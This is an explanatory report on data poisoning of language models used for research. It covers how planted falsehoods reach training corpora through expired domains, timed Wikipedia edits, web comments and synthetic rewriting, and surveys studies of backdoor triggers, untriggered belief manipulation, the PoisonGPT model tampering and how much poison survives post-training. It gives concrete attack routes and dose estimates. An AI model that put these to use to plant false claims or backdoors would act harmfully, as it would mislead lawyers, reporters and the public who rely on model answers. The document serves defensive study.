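# Data poisoning and planted misinformation in language models used for research

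## What is data poisoning, and how does it differ from other causes of false answers?

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. This report covers language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each learns from a training corpus, which is all the text its developer uses to train it, and much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. A government, a company or an activist group can therefore write pages that misstate a law, a court ruling or a competitor's record, hoping that a later model will repeat the falsehood to people who never saw the pages. A planted claim is a false statement that someone has put into training data or web sources for this purpose.

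Many false answers have causes other than poisoning. Models invent facts, repeat people's honest mistakes, and copy false claims from pages they look up while answering. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing what text a model takes in, when it does so, and who wrote it.

### What a model learns, and who supplies the text

A language model learns by guessing the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random, but after millions of sentences the model tends to guess "right", "around" or "back". Each round of guessing slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of the text they are trained on is slightly overstated,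 because researchers have extracted fragments of New York Times articles from models, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. But a model does not store the address of the page where it learned a fact, so a claim learned in training reaches the reader without a source to open.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full, which the makers of commercial chatbots do not do. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 to 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi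 and colleagues, 2026), 97% of the available source documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

OpenAI discloses less. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions "trillions of tokens" and lists public, licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. The public data includes forums, blogs and posts, and the licensed data comes from partners, including the Government of Iceland. OpenAI excludes sites it knows have paywalls and filters out hate speech, adult content and spam. None of its published examples of filters checks whether a statement is true, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this much data by hand.

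Some developers then train a finished model further on text from one field, still by next-word prediction. This is called continued pretraining. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, a 2026 technical report, describes a Chinese legal model built this way. The developers took an existing general model and trained it further on statutes, court rulings, contracts, legal books and journal papers, mixing in general text so that it would keep its other abilities. They then trained it on example instructions and connected it to a document search. A survey, *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), finds this approach typical of legal models and identifies case documents as the most important data for it. The specialised corpus is far smaller than the web, so a single false document makes up a larger share of it, but court records are harder for an outsider to write than a blog.

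Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write model answers for it to imitate and compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This takes far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of its pretraining. Most of the people who supply the data are paid trainers, employees and researchers, but some are ordinary users. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's recipe, lists some 2.1 million examples, of which 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, argue that an attacker with access to post-training data could do more damage, but that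 developers often check this data by hand, while pretraining corpora are too large to verify. Pretraining is the easier target for an outsider who wants to spread a false story.

After training, the model's parameters no longer change, and new text can reach it only alongside the question. In retrieval, the system searches the web or a document store and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from the question, the documents and what it learned in training. NIST gives the example of a financial assistant that receives a company's quarterly results together with a user's question about cash flow. If the results are wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too, even though nobody has changed the model.

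### Five causes of a false answer

| Cause | Who acts | When | Does switching off web search remove the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Nobody; the model fills a gap | While answering | No |
| Honest error in a source | An author who believes the error | Before training, or before a search finds the page | Only if the error came from a page the model looked up |
| Data poisoning | An outsider who plants text | Before or during training | No |
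| Retrieval manipulation | An outsider who publishes pages for models to find | Usually after training, at any time before the answer | Yes, unless a training run has also taken in the pages |
| Developer steering | The company that builds or deploys the model | During training, or through standing instructions at answer time | Usually not |

Hallucination, a plausible falsehood that the model itself produces, can occur without any bad text in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They explain that producing a true statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, and they prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that yes-or-no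 task, even if the training data contain no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training does not fix this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. The docket number of a minor ruling is much like a birthday, so when a model gets one wrong, hallucination should be ruled out before poisoning is suspected.

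Real corpora contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these "errors and half-truths" to raise the rate further. An honest mistake in a source affects the model in the same way as a planted claim. The two differ in the author's intent, which the answer does not reveal and outsiders often cannot establish. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes how Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading web pages. Alexa's use of those pages is not evidence that anyone wrote them with Alexa in mind.

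Data poisoning and retrieval manipulation are both deliberate, and people often confuse them. NIST distinguishes them by whether the attacker controls part of the training data or the documents that a model reads while answering. For retrieval manipulation, NIST focuses mainly on pages containing planted instructions for the model to obey. Here the term also covers pages that simply state a falsehood in a confident tone, since that may be enough to mislead a model. A manipulated page can work as soon as a search engine lists it, usually leaves a link that the reader can follow, and stops working when it disappears from the results. Poisoned training data takes effect only when a new model is trained on it, and removing the falsehood may require retraining.

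One campaign can target both search and training. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, a column of October 2026, recounts a Guardian report on a fake US think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm built the site with Israeli government money. The column warns that a chatbot's maker keeps whatever the chatbot takes in forever and turns it into training data, "where citations and sources vanish". The quoted words fairly describe what training does to a source, but the rest of the claim goes too far. OpenAI states that it keeps training data only as long as reasonably necessary and lets users withhold their conversations from training. A page that a model looks up today enters a later corpus only if a crawler collects it and the filters pass it. The same question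 of whether false claims reach chatbots through search or training arises with the pro-Russian Pravda network and a reporter's hoax about hot-dog eating.

Finally, developers can slant their own models. They choose the training corpus, write the guidelines for post-training, and can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every conversation. NIST describes these as ordinary tools for shaping a model's behaviour, but a developer could also use them to make a model favour one account of a border dispute. This is not poisoning, because the developer is entitled to make these choices, but the user sees the same result, a false or slanted answer with no visible cause. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for cases where someone tampers with a finished model and passes it on to others.

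Switching off search is thus a useful first test, but it cannot distinguish poisoning from hallucination or steering. A single changed answer also proves little because, as OpenAI explains, a model picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that is switched on by a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested three backdoors, including one that made the model produce gibberish whenever a secret string appeared in the question. Without the string, the model behaved like a clean one. Their fourth attack, called belief manipulation, had no trigger. They trained models on invented dialogues in which the assistant always preferred one printer brand to another, or always got a factual comparison wrong, for example by saying that the Yangtze is longer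 than the Nile. Any user who asks about the subject is exposed to the planted answer.

This untriggered kind matters more for misinformation. A backdoor suits an attacker who will type the question, but someone who wants the public to believe a falsehood about a court cannot expect lawyers and reporters to type a secret string. They will ask an ordinary question, so the false answer has to appear without a trigger. This makes the attack harder to hide. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor, whereas anyone who asks the right question can find an untriggered falsehood, including the developer's own testers. Testers may still miss it, because there are far more laws, rulings and organisations than any test can cover.

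The line between triggered and untriggered attacks is not sharp. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built models that slanted their output when a chosen name appeared. A summariser, for instance, wrote favourable summaries of any article that mentioned a certain politician or company and normal summaries of everything else. The summaries remained accurate by the standard measures. The name is technically a trigger, but ordinary users supply it every time they ask about the person or company, so for the purposes of misinformation the attack belongs with the untriggered ones.

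Early research on data poisoning used triggers and small models, although cruder poisoning had already hit Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 examples to the roughly 67,000 used to train a model to recognise positive and negative reviews. The model then classified every negative test sentence about a James Bond film as positive. When the added examples omitted the film's title, so that a search for it would not find them, the attack still worked on 49% of the sentences. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov moved from flipping a label to slanting whole texts about a named subject. Carlini and colleagues (2024) then studied the web-scale corpora behind modern chatbots and showed that an attacker could buy web addresses that published datasets point to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before the site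 makes a periodic copy. They estimated conservatively that 6.5% of the English edition was open to such edits. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on poisoned corpora, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor regardless of the model's size. Graf and colleagues have since traced text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites through the filters and into trained models.

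### Institutional and legal claims, and research that relies on them

The falsehoods of most concern here are institutional or legal claims, meaning statements about what a law says, what a court or agency decided, or what an organisation did or holds. Tian and Rizoiu study a real example from January 2020, during the Australian bushfires, when Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police update of 6 January reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The posts presented the total for all legal action as the number of arson arrests.

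Claims of this sort are attractive to plant because they seem to come from an authority. "Police arrested 183 arsonists" sounds like a fact that somebody else has established, while "arsonists caused the fires" would sound like an opinion. Few readers can judge such claims by common sense. Most people would doubt that Berlin is the capital of France, but few know roughly how many arson charges to expect in a bad fire season, or what is in the third paragraph of a foreign statute.

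They are also easier to check than most misinformation, because an official record usually exists. One police bulletin settles the bushfire claim, but there is no equivalent record of which printer is better. However, some decisions remain unpublished, some are available only in a language the reader does not know, and there may be no record of what an organisation privately intends. Readers also have to trust the institution that keeps the record.

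Research here covers literature reviews, legal research, policy briefings, journalism, and reports that AI agents write unattended. In each case, someone asks a model a factual question and passes the answer on to other readers. A lawyer who looks up the cited statute or a reporter who calls the agency can still catch an error. Agents leave fewer chances for these checks because, as NIST describes them, they feed the output of one step back into the model as input for the next. A false statement about a ruling in an early note can therefore become a premise of the finished report before any person has read it.

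## How does false text on the web get into a model's training data?

False text on the web has to get through several stages before a model can learn from it. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, has to find the page. The developer's software then extracts the readable text, throws out pages that are in the wrong language or look poorly written, and removes duplicates. Some developers also have a language model rewrite what is left. Most pages drop out along the way, so publishing a falsehood does not guarantee that any model will learn it.

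Early poisoning researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and they studied what damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get anything into the data. They found two ways, both of which relied on knowing in advance which pages a dataset would include.

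### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Some datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright and privacy problems, to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses and each user downloads the content. That content may differ from what the makers saw, because a domain name lapses when its owner stops paying for it, and anyone can then buy it. Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets in 2022. An attacker with $1,000 could have taken control of at least 0.02% of the images in each dataset, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. In two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01%. One of the two was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent compiling it.

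To check whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, served no content from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier poisoning by searching two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match was a domain speculator showing advertisements.

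The attack matters less for language models than one might infer from the $60 figure. All ten datasets consist of images, and the buyer of a domain could change a picture but not its caption. Common Crawl's archive stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain later does not alter the saved copy.

The second attack targets text from Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers on its live site and instead offers developers periodic copies of the whole encyclopaedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if an article is copied before they do, the vandalised version stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying followed a predictable schedule, and 18 months of edit records showed that about a third of reversals took more than an hour. From this, they estimated that 6.5% of English articles were open to a well-timed edit. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier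 to poison than the English one. The median across editions was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers did not edit any articles, and Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates.

Some of this has since been fixed. Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, which changes if the file changes at all, and the researchers added a hash check to the most widely used download tool. The check discards many images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

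For Wikipedia, the paper recommended copying articles in random order, or delaying each copy to give editors time to undo malicious edits. It estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would let editors undo 90% of malicious edits in time, up from 50%. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now marks the old text copies as deprecated and directs users to a new kind of export. A Wikimedia work ticket, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, describes a plan to build the exports from a stored table of page histories and switch off the old process. The downloads page mentions neither a waiting period nor a random order, so it is unclear whether the change keeps malicious edits from being copied before editors undo them.

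### From web page to corpus

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open Olmo 3 models. Nearly everything else comes from ordinary websites through Common Crawl. An attacker cannot know which of these sites a developer will use, and each stage of processing removes a large share of what the crawler collected.

Website owners make the first selection. Many use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and nearly 500 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred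 Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and the study measured permissions, not the contents of any corpus. But if crawlers obey, false pages make up a larger share of the text they can collect when careful publishers block them, even without any effort by an attacker. The sample contained only news sites, so it does not show whether courts and agencies are also blocking crawlers.

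The saved page then goes through text extraction software, which is meant to keep the article and drop menus, scripts and layout code. Graf and colleagues compared how well two ways of putting text on other people's websites, buying advertisements and posting comments, work at this stage. Advertising fails because an ad network usually fills its slot by running a script when a reader opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts, about three quarters of the slots held an advertisement, but it was in a separate frame whose contents are not part of the page's text. The few slots with readable text held only Google's own topic suggestions and stray code.

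This result covers only automated advertising. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which the site's owner approves and which appear as ordinary text on the page, so their test does not rule out sponsored articles as a route into training data.

Comments are more likely to be kept because they are usually in the page's own text. To avoid posting anything on real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in archived pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words in total. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

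The pages then go through filters. In the Dolma 3 process, 28.8% of these pages passed rules such as those on length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a classifier trained to recognise good writing. Together, these rates leave about 5.5% of the pages. With their original comments, 7.2% of pages passed, so the planted text made little difference. The filters score each page as a whole, so a short false comment under a decent article passes or fails with the article.

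These filters don't check whether a statement is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this on text from Poison Fountain, a service for website owners who want to sabotage AI training. It answers crawlers with fluent text and computer code full of deliberate errors. Three annotators checked a sample by hand and found at least one defect in 69.6% of the text documents and a fabricated fact in 41.8%. The researchers then ran the service's text, random web pages and genuine technical manuals through their own reproductions of three other published filtering processes, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM.

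| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Deliberately wrong text from Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

More of the sabotaged text than of the random pages passed two of the three filtering processes, but much of that gap arose because only 28.1% of the random pages were in English. Real manuals are a more informative comparison. When the filters removed false text, it was because the text was laid out like technical documentation, and FineWeb removed even more of the real manuals. The classifiers that score writing quality did not help either. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of the false text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

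Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also took three sets of poisoned examples from earlier research, all known to change a model's behaviour, and compared each with its clean original. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often. Using a language model to do the checking might not solve the problem. Six models given the annotators' instructions agreed only weakly to moderately with the annotators, who agreed with one another almost perfectly.

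Deduplication removes repeated copies of a page, so it works against an attacker who puts the same page at many addresses. For example, only 55 of the 179 pages that Common Crawl had saved from one homemade generator of junk text were distinct. Deduplication made no difference in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, where each comment was on a different page.

Some developers add a last stage, synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web text into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages containing four kinds of poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had designed for their 2024 study. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, a secret trigger phrase in 6.7%, and the claim that one company's product is better than another's in 65.3%. The product claim survived more often because a model told to preserve a paragraph's meaning also preserves a false meaning.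 The instructions asked for English like Wikipedia's, so a claim from a blog comment may end up reading like an encyclopaedia entry. The test used one rewriting model and one set of instructions, and other combinations could keep more or less of the poison.

### How much planted text gets through?

Graf and colleagues combine the stages into one estimate:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

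P(include) is the probability that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page from the crawl ends with that text in the training corpus. P(injectable) is the probability that an outsider can put text on the page, P(captured) the probability that the text then survives extraction, and P(not filtered) the probability that the page passes the filters after that. For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. The other two are the 71.9% and 5.5% given above:

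0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which does not match its own calculation of 0.13%. Either figure is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, and Graf and colleagues use this comparison to argue that comments are the larger opening for planting false text. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents in the finished corpus. A comment of some 40 words is also a small part of its page, whereas an editor can change all of a Wikipedia article.

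The estimate also implies how many pages an attacker would need to try. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with about 250 documents, and 250 divided by 0.0013 is roughly 190,000 attempted pages. Automated spam can reach that scale. The attacker would place only about 6,300 comments, because nearly all of those pages would have no comment section. But the 250 figure comes from experiments with backdoors, and planting a false belief may take more documents.

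The formula also leaves out several obstacles. It counts any page with a comment section as injectable, although many sites require an account to comment. An appendix to the paper lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or 23%, accept comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempted pages would rise above 800,000. This correction is rough. The appendix counts more pages with comments than the total number of pages scanned in the main text, so the two must come from different samples. The simulation also had no moderators or spam filters to delete the planted comments, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge. It also started from pages already in the archive, whereas in a real attack the crawler would have to visit the page after the comment appeared and before anybody removed it.

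The estimate for the filters comes from one open process, Dolma 3. The three processes that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reproduced kept between 0.2% and 15.3% of random pages, so another process could keep far fewer of the same comments, or somewhat more. Outsiders cannot run the test on the crawlers and filters that companies use for commercial chatbots. The 0.13% figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for an open corpus, and is probably an upper estimate for an attacker who posts at random.

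In a small real-world check, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of eight websites that Reddit users had named as running tools against AI crawlers. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. They found none from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because it returned only "too many requests" errors.

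Archived pages don't always reach a training corpus, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, which has been released in full. Its crawls end in June 2025, too early to include Poison Fountain but late enough to include pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated text. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two of the crawls. Those crawls had captured 36 maze pages, and one of them was in FineWeb. It contained text about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and the language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is close to the 3.0% of archived maze pages kept by the researchers' reproduction of FineWeb's process. The page is nonsense and makes no claim that a model could usefully repeat, but it shows that text from a hostile website can enter a published training corpus.

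### Narrower ways in

The open web supplies much more training text than any other source, but text an attacker plants there is less likely to stay in the training data than text planted elsewhere.

False text can also enter through specialist corpora used for continued pretraining. Any general web text that developers mix in has the problems described above. In a legal corpus such as LuWen's, the weakest point is probably the commentary in books and journals. An article that misreports a court's holding is much easier to publish than a false judgment, and a filter that selects legal writing would probably keep it. This is an inference from the corpora's contents, not a measured result.

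False text can enter post-training through shared sets of example conversations. Developers reuse each other's published sets, so a bad example in a popular one can reach many models. Outsiders may control only part of the text in these sets, though. In the WildChat conversations used to train Olmo 3, members of the public wrote the questions and a chatbot wrote the answers, so an outsider would have to get the chatbot to state the falsehood.

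Insiders can poison a dataset more easily than outsiders can. Carlini and colleagues designed their defences assuming that the people who compile and distribute datasets are honest. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could change the list of addresses, or send altered data to some users and clean data to others. A fingerprint made after the change would match the altered file, so checking it would not reveal the tampering. The researchers suggest public logs of each dataset's contents, like those already used for website security certificates, so that users could confirm they all received the same data.

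A website's owner can also alter the data it releases from its own site. The volunteer who uploaded *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*, a copy of the posts on a network of question-and-answer sites, reports that the company began adding "watermarking/data poisoning" to its official releases in June 2025. The December release appeared to be free of it when the volunteer wrote. That description is the volunteer's, not the company's, and a watermark that shows who copied the data is very different from an attempt to make a model believe something. Still, a publisher's official copy can contain text that none of its users wrote. Volunteers keep a public list of the known additions so others can filter them out.

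Finally, an attacker can skip the training data and tamper with a finished model. Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated this in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company took GPT-J-6B, a freely available model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a published editing technique to change one fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, under a name one letter different from EleutherAI's. The altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard test, so a user who relied on test scores would not have noticed the change.

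PoisonGPT is an example of what NIST calls model poisoning, although it is often cited as data poisoning. No false text entered a training corpus, so filtering web pages does not prevent this kind of attack. A user would catch the substituted model by checking who published it and comparing the file's fingerprint with the one from the original developer. The risk is greater for a law firm or newsroom that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers. People who use a commercial chatbot through the company's own website are largely protected from it.

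## How much false text does it take to change what a model asserts?

Published answers range from 250 documents to most of the training text. They differ so widely because researchers planted different things, at different stages of training, and measured the amount of false text in different ways. Some count documents or tokens, while others give a poison rate, which is the share of training tokens or documents that the attacker supplied. A poison rate of 0.001% means 520,000 tokens in a corpus of 52 billion, but 59 million in the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3.

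Most of the evidence comes from five experiments. Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues poisoned models during pretraining, as did Alber, Yang and colleagues in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) continued the pretraining of finished models on false statements. In the table, a dash means there is no comparable figure.

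| Study | Model size (parameters) | Stage | Dose | Trigger | Measured effect | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Pretraining | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Yes | Gibberish after the trigger, at every size | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, belief manipulation | 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens, about 100 million | No | Preference for the planted answer over its rival | A consistent rise, of no more than 25 points |
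| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Pretraining | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | No | Preference for one brand, up 11 to 19 points in the largest model | Up 2 to 3 points in the largest model |
| Alber and colleagues | — | Pretraining | 0.001% of tokens | No | Harmful medical answers, up 4.8% | — |
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 billion to 7 billion | Continued pretraining | 10% to 100% of the new text | No | False answers to 5–9% of questions at the lowest dose, over 55% at the highest | Not tested |

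### Planting a backdoor

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Models trained on enough of these documents produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and wrote normally otherwise. The experiment shows how easily a model learns to react to a phrase, but it doesn't show how easily a model learns a falsehood, because the documents made no false claims.

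The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 means visibly damaged text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the extra clean text gave no protection. A possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the dilution.

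The success of a backdoor that switched a model from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found this by resuming the training of a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and varying the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor slowly weakened when they then trained the model on clean text alone. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For one of Meta's Llama models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

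Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their attack to make models produce gibberish survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Their attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed even at 0.1%, because the models never learned to give coherent harmful answers. The amount of poison needed therefore seems to depend on how complicated the behaviour is. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a behaviour can be, so the 250-document figure cannot be applied to planting a false account of a court ruling.

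### Shifting an ordinary answer

Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation, which has no trigger, is closer to misinformation. They chose 50 comparisons of rival products and 50 of facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, they had a language model write 50 questions with answers. They put 40 in the training data with the planted answer and kept 10 for testing. After post-training, they compared the probabilities a model gave to a reply supporting the planted answer and to one supporting its rival. This is a direct probe, a test that asks for the disputed fact outright or compares the likelihoods of the true and false answers.

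The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues show the size of the effect only in charts whose scales end at 25 percentage points, so the net change was at most a quarter of the test questions. They tried this attack only at a poison rate of 0.1%, which is 100 million tokens in their corpus of 100 billion. If they divided those tokens evenly among the 100 comparisons, each planted claim received about a million. Their often-quoted finding that 0.001% is enough applies only to the gibberish attack.

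Graf and colleagues reused three of the product pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and varied the dose. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, and each poisoned model received planted text about a single pair. For the largest model, the lowest dose works out as follows:

1.3 billion parameters × 40 tokens = 52 billion training tokens

52 billion × 0.001% = 520,000 poisoned tokens

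A clean model of this size favoured the attacker's brand 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. With 520,000 poisoned tokens, the figure rose by 11.2 points to 63.7%. The rise over the clean model was 18.7 points with 5.2 million poisoned tokens and 19.0 points with 52 million, so nearly all of the effect was present by about five million tokens.

At the 0.001% rate, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This might suggest that larger models are easier to poison, but they also trained on more text, so the same rate gave them more poison. Converting the rates into token counts removes most of the difference:

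| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 points |

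The amount of planted text predicts the shift better than its share of the corpus does, although the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted less than the 150-million-parameter one on a similar amount. This suggests that Souly and colleagues' finding about backdoors may also apply to untriggered preferences, at least before post-training. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, an attacker might need half a million tokens for an 11-point shift if the amount determines the effect, but 59 million if the share does.

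An attacker would need roughly 10,000 planted comments in the finished corpus to reach half a million tokens, since a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens long. At the 0.13% inclusion rate, the attacker would have to try some 8 million pages, compared with the 190,000 estimated for 250 documents. The estimate of 190,000 may also be too low. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of such a comment, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

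### How much survives post-training?

Most of the brand preference disappeared when Graf and colleagues turned their models into assistants through instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations. None of these conversations contained poison. In the largest model, the shifts of 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the effect. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each of the three brand pairs, so a shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance.

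Planted text that looked like ordinary prose had the least effect after instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues tested three formats: a chat transcript with labelled speakers, a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", and an unlabelled exchange of the same kind. Before instruction tuning, each format shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points at the highest dose. Afterwards, the shift was 2.6 points for the chat transcript, 2.2 for the "Q" and "A" format, and −0.3, effectively zero, for the unlabelled text. Perhaps the labelled formats lasted better because they resemble people's conversations with an assistant. An attacker who avoids those formats to escape notice may lose most of the effect.

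Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters after both instruction tuning and training on human preferences. A larger dose does not explain the difference, since Graf and colleagues used up to 52 million tokens on a single pair of brands, while Zhang and colleagues used perhaps a million per comparison. But the two groups used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in the chat formats of five existing models. Their 7-billion-parameter model was also trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 40 in Graf and colleagues' study. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study isolates them. It remains unclear how much of an untriggered falsehood would survive in a commercial assistant.

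### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues studied harm across a whole subject by simulating an attack on the Pile, a public training corpus, in which they added medical misinformation written by a language model. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, one falsehood they explored was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

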